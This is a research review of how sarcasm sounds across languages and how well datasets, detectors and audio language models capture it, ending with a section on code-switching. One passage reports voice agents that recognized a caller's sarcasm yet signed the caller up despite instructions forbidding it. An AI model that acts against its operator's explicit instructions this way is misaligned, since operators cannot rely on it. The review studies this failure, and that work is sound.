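These speakers lowered their pitch, contrary to the 2009 result. Lan and Mok suggest the results may differ because some of the 2009 sentences were unnatural in Cantonese, the prompts were written, and the speakers had emigrated to Canada, where English may have influenced their intonation. The last reason is unconvincing because English speakers lower their pitch for sarcasm, so English influence should have made the 2009 speakers do the same. The newer study's larger sample and more natural prompts are better reasons to trust its result.

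Whether sarcasm raises or lowers pitch seems to vary between languages. Most experiments on English have found lower pitch. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *When Models Hear What They Expect* that the direction varies even among studies of English, but the three studies they cite for higher pitch tested speakers of Italian, French and Dutch.

Slower speech is the most consistent cue across languages. Besides English and Cantonese, researchers have found it in Italian, French, German and Mexican Spanish. Thai may be an exception, with speakers talking faster when they are sarcastic. Lan and Mok suggest that slowing down draws attention to a meaning that the words alone don't convey.

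### How well people recognize sarcasm by ear

Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Tatár and colleagues (2026) on how early in a sentence listeners can detect sarcasm. Eight American women read sentences such as "Lynn is really quite a" followed by a compliment, and the researchers cut each recording just before the compliment. All eight spoke more slowly when sarcastic, even in these first five syllables, but they differed in how they used pitch.

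Ninety-five listeners then judged whether each opening sounded sarcastic or sincere. They correctly identified 62% of the sarcastic openings and 84% of the sincere ones, while guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Part of the gap between the two scores comes from a tendency to answer "sincere" when in doubt. Listeners recognized one speaker's sarcasm 84% of the time and another's only 35%, although both women had slowed down.

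Complete sentences give listeners more information, but the words may still matter more than the voice. In Cheang and Pell's 2008 experiment, the speakers tried to sound sarcastic in 48 of the sentences without a stock phrase. Only 11 recordings of such sentences were labeled "sarcastic", while 106 were labeled "sincere". For the stock phrases alone, 56 recordings were labeled "sarcastic". A sarcastic voice was therefore seldom enough to make a sentence like "she is a healthy lady" sound sarcastic to people who didn't know what it was a reply to.

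Lan and Mok's 42 listeners did better, rating the sarcastic recordings 4.02 on average and the sincere ones 2.46 on a scale from 1 (very sincere) to 6 (very sarcastic). But Lan and Mok had chosen sarcastic recordings with at least one measurable cue, which made the task easier. Recordings with more cues tended to get higher ratings. The two recordings whose only cue was slow speech averaged 2.81, on the sincere side of the scale.

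Speed also did not predict which sarcastic recordings would sound most sarcastic, perhaps because 47 of the 50 were slow. Lower pitch was the best single predictor, but it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in ratings.

Recognizing sarcasm also depends on knowing the language. Lan and Mok describe an earlier test in which Cantonese and English speakers recognized sarcasm in their own language but were poor at recognizing it in the other. A system that learned how sarcasm sounds from English recordings may have the same difficulty with Cantonese.

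### Is there an ironic tone of voice?

These experiments are part of a long dispute. In 1984, Clark and Gerrig argued that an "ironic tone of voice" helps listeners recognize irony. Bryant and Fox Tree (2005), in *Is there an Ironic Tone of Voice?*, tested the idea on spontaneous remarks from talk radio. They found that ironic remarks differed acoustically from similar non-ironic ones from the same programs only in how much the loudness varied, and only in the most clear-cut examples.

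Bryant and Fox Tree also filtered the recordings to make the words unintelligible and had people rate them for irony and various emotions. The listeners did not use a separate set of vocal cues to judge irony than they used for their other judgments. Bryant and Fox Tree concluded that there is "no particular ironic tone of voice" and that listeners combine many kinds of information.

One explanation for the conflict is that researchers have studied different things. Cheang and Pell point out that irony includes playful teasing as well as sarcasm, and that the two may sound different. If so, studies that combine them could hide a pattern found only in sarcasm.

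Acting is another likely explanation. Cheang and Pell describe an experiment in which Rockwell (2000) also filtered out the words. Listeners could tell sarcastic speech from sincere speech when the speakers were acting, but not when the sarcasm was spontaneous. The acted sarcasm sounded lower, slower and louder. Most of the acoustic evidence for a sarcastic tone comes from people reading sentences in a laboratory, who may have exaggerated.

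The evidence suggests that no tone of voice always means sarcasm. Sarcastic speakers raise their pitch in some languages and lower it in others, and none of the 18 speakers in Lan and Mok's study used all eight measured cues. But speakers often do change their voices, most reliably by slowing down. A slow, low voice can also express boredom or annoyance, so it may suggest sarcasm mainly when it clashes with a cheerful word like "great". In *Verbal irony in the wild*, Bryant (2011) described the role of prosody in irony as still debated.

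### The recordings used to test systems

Developers need many labeled examples of sarcasm, and most available ones come from entertainment. MUStARD and its extension MUStARD++ contain short clips from American sitcoms. *Modeling Sarcastic Speech* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory* among the sources. MSCD comes from televised Chinese stand-up comedy. PodSarc contains spontaneous podcast speech, labeled with help from language models. *ProSarc* (Singh, Sood and colleagues, 2026) tests a sarcasm detector on three of these datasets and a small German one called MuSaG.

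| Dataset | Source | Clips | Share that are sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUStARD | English sitcoms | 690 | 50% |
| MUStARD++ | English sitcoms | 1,202 | 50% |
| MSCD | Chinese stand-up comedy | 2,705 | 49.7% |
| PodSarc, sample used by Singh and colleagues | English podcasts | 1,000 | 50% |
| MuSaG | German videos from YouTube | 213 | 56% |
| CMMA | Chinese conversations | – | 11.4% |

Chen and colleagues measured 66 acoustic features in MUStARD++ and MSCD. They report differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group:

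$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{sarcastic}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sincere}}}{s}$$

In the sitcoms, sarcastic clips had louder peaks (*d* = 0.47), lower average pitch (−0.36) and longer duration (0.32) than sincere ones. These differences are small. If the durations follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.32 means a random sarcastic clip is longer than a random sincere one about 59% of the time.

The differences were larger in the stand-up comedy. Sarcastic clips had more total pause time (0.80), longer duration (0.76) and more pitch peaks (0.74). Chen and colleagues take the longer durations as support for the earlier finding that sarcasm is slower. But the laboratory speakers said the same words with and without sarcasm, whereas a comedian's sarcastic lines may contain more words. Pause time and the number of pitch peaks also tend to increase with length, so all three differences could partly reflect longer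 lines.

### Why test scores can mislead

Sitcom actors and comedians want the audience to notice the sarcasm, so their delivery may be easier to recognize than that of a customer complaining to an airline. Singh and colleagues' detector, trained and tested separately on each dataset, had an F1 of 75.3 on MUStARD++ but 62.9 on the podcasts. The podcasts also differ in other ways, such as recording quality and label reliability, so acting may not explain the whole drop.

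Audience laughter is another problem, because many sarcastic lines are jokes and a program could score well by detecting the laughter that follows them. Both MUStARD++ and MSCD contain studio laughter. Chen and colleagues used software to remove it before their tests, but any that remained could still affect the results, including the loudness measurements.

A detector can also learn who is speaking instead of how they speak. If one sitcom character makes most of the sarcastic remarks, a program that recognizes the actor's voice can label many clips correctly without detecting sarcasm, but it would fail on new speakers. Developers can check for this by testing on people whose voices were not in the training data.

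Even without these problems, the equal numbers of sarcastic and sincere clips make detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. On MUStARD++, Singh and colleagues' detector found about 80% of the sarcastic clips. About 72% of the clips it flagged were sarcastic, so it must also have flagged about 32% of the sincere clips. The next table shows the results for 1,000 remarks if the 80% and 32% rates stayed the same and only the share of sarcasm changed.

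| | Half sarcastic, as in MUStARD++ | 11.4% sarcastic, as in CMMA |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic remarks | 500 | 114 |
| Sarcastic remarks flagged | 398 | 91 |
| Sincere remarks flagged | 158 | 279 |
| Share of flagged remarks that are sarcastic | 72% | 25% |

At CMMA's rate, three out of four flagged remarks would be sincere. An agent that relied on this detector would often treat sincere thanks as a complaint. Sarcasm may be more or less common in calls to a voice agent than in CMMA, but it is unlikely to make up half of what callers say.

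The share of sarcastic clips in a dataset also affects what counts as a good F1. On a balanced dataset, a program that labels every clip sarcastic has 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 67. Singh and colleagues' detector scored 62.9 on the podcasts, although it labeled 64% of the clips correctly and the program would label only 50% correctly. At CMMA's lower rate of sarcasm, the same program's F1 would fall to about 20. A program that labeled every remark sincere would be right 88.6% of the time on CMMA without detecting any sarcasm.

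## What audio language models respond to when they judge sarcasm

In most tests, audio language models rely on the words when the words and the speaker's tone of voice disagree. They receive both, so they could in principle detect that "Great, another meeting" is a complaint.

### Words over tone

In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave six audio language models recordings together with text that contradicted the voice. The text might be cheerful while the speaker sounded angry, or describe a man while the voice was a woman's. On average, the models' answers followed the text 78% of the time. Without the sarcasm items, the figure was 86%, so the models relied on the text less for sarcasm than for emotion or the speaker's identity.

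*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions about the emotion a speaker is expressing. Some recordings contain neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken in an angry, sad or happy voice. In others, the words and the voice express the same emotion. The benchmark also includes sarcastic sitcom clips, in which the words suggest one emotion and the delivery another, and sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs. For everything except the wordless sounds, the models answered from the transcript, from the recording, and from both together.

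| Model | Neutral words: recording only | Neutral words: recording and transcript | Sarcastic clips: recording and transcript | Sounds without words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% | 41.7% | 42.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0% | 19.8% | 39.1% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3% | 25.3% | 39.1% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 18.0% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5% | 15.2% | 36.0% | 22.7% |
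| Always choosing the most common emotion | 16.9% | 16.9% | 39.0% | 32.6% |

Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy at identifying the speaker's emotion in neutrally worded sentences fell from 34.0% to 19.8% when it received the transcript along with the audio. The transcript contained no information about the emotion, but it made the model more likely to answer "neutral". On the sarcastic clips, only Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly beat always naming the most common emotion.

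The voice affected the models' answers about sarcastic clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly chose happiness, surprise, sadness or "neutral" when it had only the transcript. It chose "ridicule" or "frustration" for a large share of the clips when it had the recording, whatever the speaker was feeling. The other models behaved similarly. The models seem to have detected a conflict between words and voice without identifying the speaker's emotion.

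Models also differ in how much they rely on words. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compared how three models described the tone of sentences spoken in seven styles. By its measure, the content of the sentence accounted for 97.7% of Qwen2-Audio's judgments but 27.2% of the newer Qwen2.5-Omni's. The measure exaggerates the role of content for every model, but the gap between these two was still large after a correction.

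### Information that the answers leave out

A model could fail to respond to tone because its audio encoder loses the information or because the language model doesn't use it. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, looked for where the failure occurs in four models, using recordings in which speakers said the same or nearly the same words as a question and a statement, or with different emotions. With the logit lens, the technique Kim used to trace missing fillers, they could read the correct category from the model's late layers in 8 of 11 combinations of model and recordings. In 7 of the 11, the model's answers still depended less on the voice than on a written description of the same cue. The exception was Phi-4, which lost most of the information about emotion before it reached the language model.

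A model's answers can be far less accurate than the information in its layers would allow. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two stretches of speech had the higher pitch. A simple classifier could read the answer from the fourth layer of Google's Gemma-4 12B with 97.9% accuracy, but the model itself answered correctly 49.4% of the time, no better than chance.

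Training can close much of this gap. Peng and colleagues added a small set of weights to Qwen2.5-Omni and trained them, which raised the model's accuracy on questions about stress, intonation and similar patterns from 34.0% to 78.4%, compared with 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This improvement is little evidence about sarcasm, because sarcasm appeared in the training only among questions about content, where they kept the model's answers close to its original ones.

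Commercial voice systems can also detect sarcasm and still act as if the speaker were sincere. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four systems play a recruiter seeking volunteers for a food drive, with instructions to check whether a caller who agreed was actually willing. A synthetic caller replied "Wow, what a fantastic opportunity" and ended with "Sign me up", in either a sincere or a mocking voice. All five people who listened to the mocking version recognized the sarcasm. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni signed the caller up in all five runs with each voice.

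Bartelds and colleagues then played the mocking and sincere versions of the opening reply to each system 20 times each and asked whether the speaker sounded sarcastic. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus answered yes all 20 times for the mocking version and never for the sincere one. GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini also answered yes more often for the mocking version. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash did the opposite, answering yes 4 times for the mocking version and 20 times for the sincere one. There was only one clip of each kind, so these counts reflect repeated answers about the same voice, not accuracy across callers.

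Stronger instructions barely helped. Even when the prompt forbade signing up a caller whose tone suggested insincerity, only Gemini turned the mocking caller down, and it did so in only one of five runs. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that judges sarcasm correctly when asked will act on that judgment.

### Sarcasm detection before and after training

Most research on sarcasm in these models asks them directly whether a clip is sarcastic. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) had four models label clips from the English sitcoms of MUStARD++ and the Chinese stand-up comedy of MSCD. They tested each model zero-shot (without labeled examples) and again after fine-tuning it on part of the same dataset. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for sarcastic clips and the F1 for sincere ones. Because about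 half the clips are sarcastic, random answers would score about 50, and giving every clip the same answer about 33.

| Model | Input | Chinese: zero-shot | Chinese: fine-tuned | English: zero-shot | English: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Text | 48.5 | 70.9 | 51.2 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Sound | 35.6 | 78.6 | 52.7 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Video frames | 35.0 | 67.9 | 35.9 | 61.0 |
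| Qwen2.5-Omni | Text, sound and video frames | 56.3 | 80.3 | 62.2 | 70.1 |

Before fine-tuning, most of the models did little better than guessing. Qwen2-Audio's score of 35.6 on the Chinese clips means it gave nearly all of them the same answer. Fine-tuning helped every model, and the two that take audio input reached the highest scores. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once, and the English test set has 181 clips, so the gap between 67.4 and 70.1 could be due to chance.

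They also trained a small classifier on Qwen2-Audio's internal representations of the recordings. It scored 75.3 on the Chinese clips and 66.8 on the English ones, far above the model's zero-shot answers. As with pitch in Gemma, the model contained more relevant information than it used in its answers. But its representations encode both the words and the voice, so the classifier may have relied on either.

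Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni the transcripts alone, then the transcripts with the recordings. In both Chinese and English, adding the recordings mainly made the model more likely to answer "sarcastic". On the 406 Chinese test clips, it found 34 sarcastic clips it had missed, but also called 43 more sincere clips sarcastic. None of its answers on these clips changed from sarcastic to sincere. On the English clips, it corrected 23 misses and added 11 false alarms. Its macro-F1 therefore fell from 58.4 to 54.8 in Chinese and rose from 53.9 to 61.8 in English.

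### What changes when a voice accompanies the transcript

Chen and colleagues (not the team that made LISTEN) tried to find out what in the sound causes these false alarms. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni and the newer, larger Qwen3-Omni on the same two datasets, without fine-tuning. One member of the team also worked on Li and colleagues' evaluation.

Each model judged every clip under five conditions. In two of them, Chen and colleagues muffled the speech by removing all sound above 300 hertz, which kept the melody and rhythm but made the words unintelligible. A speech recognizer got 91% of the characters wrong on the muffled English clips. The table gives the F1 score for sarcastic clips on the largest part of each dataset.

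| Input | English: Qwen2.5-Omni | English: Qwen3-Omni | Chinese: Qwen2.5-Omni | Chinese: Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 63.2 | 67.2 | 59.5 | 67.7 |
| Speech | 52.3 | 66.6 | 63.1 | 69.6 |
| Muffled speech | 50.3 | 23.7 | 59.0 | 11.6 |
| Transcript and speech | 60.3 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.5 |
| Transcript and muffled speech | 58.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 | 69.4 |

None of these scores is impressive, since a program that called every clip sarcastic would score about 67. Adding speech to the transcript raised both models' scores in Chinese but slightly lowered them in English. Chen and colleagues report gains in both languages because they average these scores with results from two smaller sets of about 180 clips each. The English gains come entirely from those smaller sets.

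The error counts are more informative than F1. When Qwen3-Omni received the speech as well as the transcript, its false alarms as a share of all clips rose by 9.8 percentage points in English and 8.6 in Chinese, while its misses fell by 7.5 and 9.7 points. Since half the clips are sincere, the English increase in false alarms amounts to about one sincere clip in five. Muffled speech raised false alarms by similar amounts (12.0 points in English and 7.6 in Chinese), so melody and rhythm must have caused most of the increase. Qwen2.5-Omni showed the same pattern in Chinese but almost no change in English.

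With audio, the model missed fewer sarcastic clips, which means it detected more true positives. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that adding audio increases false positives "without improving true positive detection". For Qwen3-Omni, new errors outnumbered corrected ones by 2.3% of all clips in English, while corrections outnumbered new errors by 1.1% in Chinese. The recordings made the model label more clips as sarcastic, whether or not they were, and its ability to tell the two kinds apart changed little.

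### High pitch and irregular pauses

To identify which acoustic features misled the models, Chen and colleagues collected the sincere clips that the models judged correctly from the transcript alone but called sarcastic when they also received the audio. They used their 66 acoustic features to compare these false alarms with other sincere clips and with sarcastic clips that the models had recognized.

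By these measurements, the false alarms sounded much more like the other sincere clips than like real sarcasm. In English, the average false alarm was more than twice as far from the average sarcastic clip as from the average sincere clip, and in Chinese it was more than three times as far. But the false alarms tended to have higher pitch and more frequent or more irregular pauses than the other sincere clips.

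The models responded to different cues from those that mark real sarcasm in the two datasets. Sarcasm lowers the pitch in the English clips, but the models associated it with higher pitch. In the Chinese clips, sarcasm is marked by total pause time and the number of pitch peaks, but the models responded to higher average pitch and pauses of uneven length. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models apply one stereotype of expressive speech to both languages.

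The false alarms differed only slightly from other sincere clips, and some other feature that accompanied higher pitch could have caused the errors. Chen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on a separate group of sincere clips that the models had judged correctly. They raised the pitch by 8.8% (about one and a half semitones) and lengthened the pauses, but kept the words and speaker the same. The models then called 19% to 41% of the Chinese clips and 34% to 61% of the English ones sarcastic.

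The highest rate, 61%, was for Qwen3-Omni with a transcript and muffled speech, a combination that no caller would produce. The experiment also began with clips that the models had got right, so some answers would probably have changed after any edit. The English edits slightly reduced sound quality too. Editing an unrelated feature for comparison would show how much of the effect is specific to pitch and pauses. The reverse experiment provides stronger support. Chen and colleagues edited the false alarms to sound more like ordinary sincere clips, which corrected 30% to 56% of them.

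The same edits also affected Gemini 3 Flash Preview, although Chen and colleagues had designed them around the errors of the Qwen models. They changed between 5% and 17% of Gemini's answers to "sarcastic", depending on the language and the input. With unedited English speech, Gemini's false alarms were 13.2 percentage points higher when it received both speech and transcript than when it received the transcript alone, and 6.3 points higher when it received only speech. Many audio language models receive only sound in normal use, so results obtained with both inputs may exaggerate how often voice agents would raise a false alarm.

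Qwen3-Omni writes out its reasoning before it answers, which hints at how these errors arise. In one sitcom clip, a character says "You had no relationship!!" and means it. The model described the voice as high-pitched and drawn-out, took the words as serious, and found a "clear contradiction between words and tone". It gave much the same explanation for the muffled version. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, but this example suggests Qwen3-Omni looks for a mismatch between a lively voice and plain words.

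### Keeping the words or keeping the prosody

Another way to find out what a model relies on is to remove one kind of information from the recording and measure how much worse the model does. *CLASH* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with four versions of each utterance, using 3,960 utterances from the Chinese conversations in CMMA and 690 from the English sitcoms in MUStARD. The main tests used a version of Qwen3-Omni that answers without writing out its reasoning.

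The first version was the original recording. The second kept the words but flattened the pitch and evened out the loudness. For Chinese recordings, Sun and colleagues only halved the pitch movements, because pitch distinguishes one Chinese word from another. The third version kept the pitch movements but blurred the speech sounds until the words were hard to understand. The fourth combined both changes, leaving little besides the timing.

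The model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the speaker was sarcastic. Sun and colleagues also recorded a score for each clip, based on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the model's next token. They evaluated these scores with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen sarcastic clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sincere one, with ties counting as half:

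$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{sarcastic}} > s_{\text{sincere}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{sarcastic}} = s_{\text{sincere}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike F1, AUROC doesn't depend on how readily the model answers "Yes" or on how many of the clips are sarcastic. A model that answered "No" every time could still have a high AUROC if it gave "No" a lower probability for the sarcastic clips.

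| Version | What remains | Chinese (CMMA) | English (MUStARD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Words and prosody | 0.734 | 0.775 |
| Words kept | Words and timing | 0.688 | 0.669 |
| Prosody kept | Pitch and timing | 0.549 | 0.370 |
| Neither kept | Mostly timing | 0.471 | 0.343 |

In Chinese, the model ordered about 69% of pairs correctly when it had the words but not the melody, and 55% when it had the melody but not the words. The English score of 0.370 is strange because it means sincere clips usually got higher scores than sarcastic ones. Clip length is the likely cause. Sarcastic clips in MUStARD average 5.8 seconds and sincere ones 4.5, and the model gave lower scores to longer clips when it couldn't make out the words.

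Sun and colleagues corrected for clip length by sorting the clips into five groups by length and weighting them so that sarcastic and sincere clips counted equally in each group. After the correction, the advantage of keeping the words over keeping the prosody was 0.148 in Chinese and 0.135 in English. The English advantage had been 0.299 before the correction, so more than half of it came from clip length. The corrected advantages are unlikely to be due to chance.

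The processing could also have damaged the sound of one version and so favored the other. To check this, Sun and colleagues replaced the flattened recordings with a speech synthesizer's neutral reading of each transcript. The advantage of words over prosody rose slightly, to 0.157 and 0.173. On a smaller set of Chinese utterances, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and a small Voxtral model also did better with the words than with the prosody, though this comparison did not correct for length.

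Prosody still helped somewhat when the words were present. The original recordings scored 0.046 higher than the flattened ones in Chinese and 0.106 higher in English. The Chinese difference almost disappeared (0.006) when Sun and colleagues compared only clips from the same conversation, but the English difference was still 0.090 when they compared only clips from the same sitcom speaker. Part of the English difference may come from misheard words, because flattening the English recordings raised a recognizer's word error rate by 11 percentage points. It may also reflect how strongly sitcom actors signal their sarcasm.

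Earlier dialogue helped more than melody when the words of the utterance were unintelligible. When the model was also given a transcript of the preceding conversation, its AUROC on Chinese clips that kept only their prosody rose from 0.549 to 0.682. With the transcript but without the melody, the AUROC was 0.673, so the model was mostly judging from the earlier dialogue. People also use the situation to recognize sarcasm, but a model's good score on clips with context is weak evidence that it responds to tone.

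### Scores that move without changing the answer

Qwen3-Omni responded to prosody. Sun and colleagues compared its scores for two versions of each clip, one with only prosody and one with neither words nor prosody. Restoring the prosody moved the score toward "Yes" for 75% of the Chinese clips and 83% of the English ones, but the answer remained "No" for every clip.

The shift was also about as large for sincere clips as for sarcastic ones. Using its size to tell the two apart gives an AUROC of 0.566 in Chinese and 0.524 in English, barely above chance. The model gave nearly the same response to any expressive voice, so a score that changes with the melody does not show that the model has learned to recognize a sarcastic voice.

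Qwen3-Omni also labeled almost no clips sarcastic in Chen and colleagues' test with muffled speech. That test used a different version of the model and a different way of hiding the words, so the result is probably not specific to one setup. The older Qwen2.5-Omni, however, labeled many of the muffled Chinese clips sarcastic, with accuracy close to chance.

Qwen3-Omni almost never answered "sarcastic" when given an expressive voice without intelligible words, but it produced many false alarms when given the same kind of voice with a transcript. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model checking for a contradiction between words and tone, which can't occur without words.

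A simpler explanation also fits both results. Suppose the model answers "Yes" when its score is above zero, and an expressive voice adds 1 to the score whatever the words are. A clip without intelligible words might start at −5 and rise to −4, which is still a "No". A sincere sentence whose words put it at −0.5 would rise to 0.5 and become a false alarm. The model would then be adding separate evidence from words and tone rather than comparing them, and the voice would change the answer only when the words had already brought the score close to zero.

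The existing results don't settle which explanation is right. In *CLASH*, words and prosody together helped more than the sum of their separate contributions on the English sitcoms, as expected if the model compared them, but not on the Chinese conversations. A more direct test would raise the pitch and lengthen the pauses in clips with and without intelligible words, then compare how much the scores change. If the model responds to contradictions between words and prosody, the scores should change more when the words are intelligible.

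Either explanation is compatible with words outweighing tone in LISTEN. The voice can change the answer when the words are ambiguous, but if the model responds to expressiveness in general, the change is as likely to be wrong as right. Making such a model more sensitive to the voice would not be enough unless it also learned which vocal features mark sarcasm in the speaker's language.

### Detectors built for sarcasm

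A detector trained only to recognize sarcasm can learn those features from labeled recordings. ProSarc, the detector from Singh and colleagues, uses only sound. One part summarizes the whole clip in ten numbers, including the average and range of the pitch, the loudness and an estimate of speaking rate. Another part tracks the voice from moment to moment using WavLM, a network that has learned general patterns of speech from unlabeled recordings. ProSarc combines the two into a score that is meant to capture how far the delivery departs from the speaker's overall tone in that clip, and uses the score to help decide whether the clip is sarcastic.

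ProSarc, a specialized detector, has an AUROC of 0.806 on MUStARD. Qwen3-Omni reached 0.775 without any training on that dataset. ProSarc's advantage there is small, and the two studies didn't use identical tests.

The departure score contributes less to this result than the choice of speech network. Using the score raised F1 in all ten training runs on MUStARD++, by about 3 points on average. Replacing the large version of WavLM with the small one lowered F1 from 75.3 to 53.2, though that comparison rests on a single run. Because networks like WavLM can also represent the words a person says, a detector that uses only sound may still rely partly on vocabulary. ProSarc's scores therefore don't prove that tone of voice alone is enough to detect sarcasm.

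ProSarc did considerably worse on less theatrical speech:

| Dataset | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUStARD (English sitcoms) | 74.4% | 77.0 | 0.806 |
| MUStARD++ (English sitcoms) | 73.3% | 75.3 | 0.784 |
| PodSarc sample (English podcasts) | 63.6% | 62.9 | 0.676 |
| MuSaG (German videos) | 61.5% | 65.6 | 0.632 |

The detector put about 68 of every 100 pairs of podcast clips in the right order, compared with 78 to 81 for sitcom clips. Singh and colleagues describe this as generalizing to spontaneous speech, but they trained ProSarc separately on each dataset. The results therefore show only that podcasts are harder, even for a detector trained on them. A detector trained on sitcoms and then used on podcasts or calls to an airline might do even worse. The German result is too uncertain to interpret because the 95% range for its F1 runs from 44.5 to 86.7.

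Sound alone may not be enough to avoid some of the remaining errors. Singh and colleagues took the 50 sitcom clips about which ProSarc was least certain and had two people label them by ear. The two agreed on 68% of the clips. A third person watched the video and found sarcasm in all 50, including 12 that both listeners had called sincere. This person's notes often mention facial expressions, such as pursed lips or a sideways glance.

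Singh and colleagues go too far in treating those 12 clips, 24% of the sample, as a minimum for the errors that any audio-only system would make on sarcasm of this kind. The viewer had to mark where the sarcasm began, peaked and ended, which may have encouraged them to find some in every clip. The sampled clips were also the hardest for the detector, so the share among ordinary clips is probably lower. And because telephone callers know that nobody can see their faces, they may put more of their sarcasm into their voices and words than television actors do.

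## Why switching languages mid-sentence is hard for speech systems

When a speaker changes language mid-sentence, a recognizer may get the words themselves wrong, whereas it can transcribe a sarcastic remark word for word and lose only the tone. For example, a caller may clearly say "Book the flight para el viernes" (for Friday), but a recognizer that expects English may still fail to transcribe the day.

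Recordings of bilingual speakers show that code-switching follows fairly regular patterns, although linguists disagree about how to describe them. It can still sound like random mixing, or like someone filling gaps in one language with words from another.

### Where speakers switch

*Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL* (Poplack, 1980) analyzed 66 hours of recordings of 20 Puerto Rican residents of one block in East Harlem, New York. The speakers switched between Spanish and English 1,835 times.

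Switching languages requires the least knowledge of grammar when the speaker only adds a tag, as in "you don't know how to speak Spanish, ¿verdad?" (right?). It requires more between complete sentences and the most inside a sentence, because the speaker then has to fit two grammars together, as in "Why make Carol sentarse atrás pa' que everybody has to move" (sit in the back so that). People who called themselves bilingual made 53% of their switches inside sentences, compared with 31% for those who called themselves mainly Spanish speakers.

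Speakers began 96% of the switches without a hesitation, a false start or a long pause. Code-switching is therefore not a kind of disfluency, and a recognizer can't rely on an "um" to predict a change of language.

Poplack proposed two rules for where people switch. Under the equivalence constraint, they tend to switch only where the word order on both sides of the switch fits both languages. One speaker said:

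| Spoken | I told him that | pa' que | la | trajera | ligero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word | I told him that | so that | it | he would bring | fast |

English puts the pronoun "it" after the verb, while Spanish puts "la" before the verb, so switching languages between the verb and its pronoun would break a rule of one language. The speaker switched before "pa' que", where the two word orders match, and stayed in Spanish to the end.

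Under the free morpheme constraint, people don't switch between a word and an ending that can't stand alone. Nobody in the recordings said "eat-iendo", with the Spanish ending for "-ing". Exceptions to either rule were rare, and fewer than 1% of the switches broke the equivalence constraint. Most of those misplaced an adjective, as in "pechos flat" (flat chests), where the English word follows the noun as a Spanish adjective would.

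Later researchers found that the equivalence constraint allows some switches that bilinguals reject and rules out others that they make. According to *Generative approaches to code-switching*, a handbook chapter, bilinguals accept "The students habían visto la película italiana" (had seen the Italian movie) but reject "The student had visto la película italiana", although English and Spanish word order match at both switch points. People also switch where the word orders conflict. A speaker of English and Farsi said "you'll buy xune-ye jaedid" (a new house), with the Farsi object after the verb, although Farsi puts objects before verbs.

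In *The second decade (1973–1983)*, Poplack (2013) replied that most of the counterexamples are single words, which she considers borrowings, and that few reflect a regular pattern in any community. The Farsi phrase has more than one word, so only her second point could apply to it. The safest reading of the constraint is that it describes what bilinguals usually do.

### The matrix language

A different account starts from the observation that the two languages in a mixed sentence seldom play equal parts. According to Myers-Scotton (2005), in *Uniform structure*, one of them, the matrix language, supplies the word order and the markers that connect parts of the clause, such as agreement between subject and verb. The other supplies content words or whole phrases. A speaker of Swahili and English said:

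| Spoken | Father | yake | ana | Datsun | ya | red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word | father | his | he has | Datsun | of | red |

The sentence means "His father has a red Datsun". Apart from the brand name, the content words are English, but the grammar is Swahili. The word for "his" follows "father", and the verb begins with the Swahili prefix for "he". "Red" comes after "Datsun", and speakers don't use the English order in sentences like this one.

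Speakers can mix languages within a single word. In Myers-Scotton's recordings from South Africa, a speaker put the English verb "treat" between Xhosa prefixes and suffixes to say that children "need to be treated" like human beings. Poplack would call "treat" a borrowing here, so the example wouldn't break her second rule. Either way, a recognizer has to find an English verb in the middle of a Xhosa word.

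*Welsh-English code-switching and the Matrix Language Frame model* (Deuchar, 2006) tested this account on a 40-minute conversation among seven women. Of its 163 mixed clauses, 89% had a clear matrix language, nearly always Welsh, and about 10% were compatible with either language. One clause fitted neither, because its verb came first, as in Welsh, but "ten-hour" came before "assistant", as in English.

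That supports the model for Welsh and English, but Myers-Scotton restricts the model to "classic" code-switching, in which one language supplies the whole frame. In "composite" code-switching, which she thinks may be more common, the frame draws on both languages. Researchers could dismiss sentences that don't fit the model by classifying them as composite, so a fair test has to count every mixed clause, as Deuchar did.

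### Borrowing, and how often people mix

Languages also take in foreign words permanently. Welsh speakers say "cwpwrdd" for "cupboard" whether or not they are mixing languages. Deuchar counted an English word as borrowed if it appeared in the main Welsh dictionary, so "cwpwrdd" was a borrowing and "ridiculous" was a switch. She admits this test is arbitrary, since dictionaries lag behind speech.

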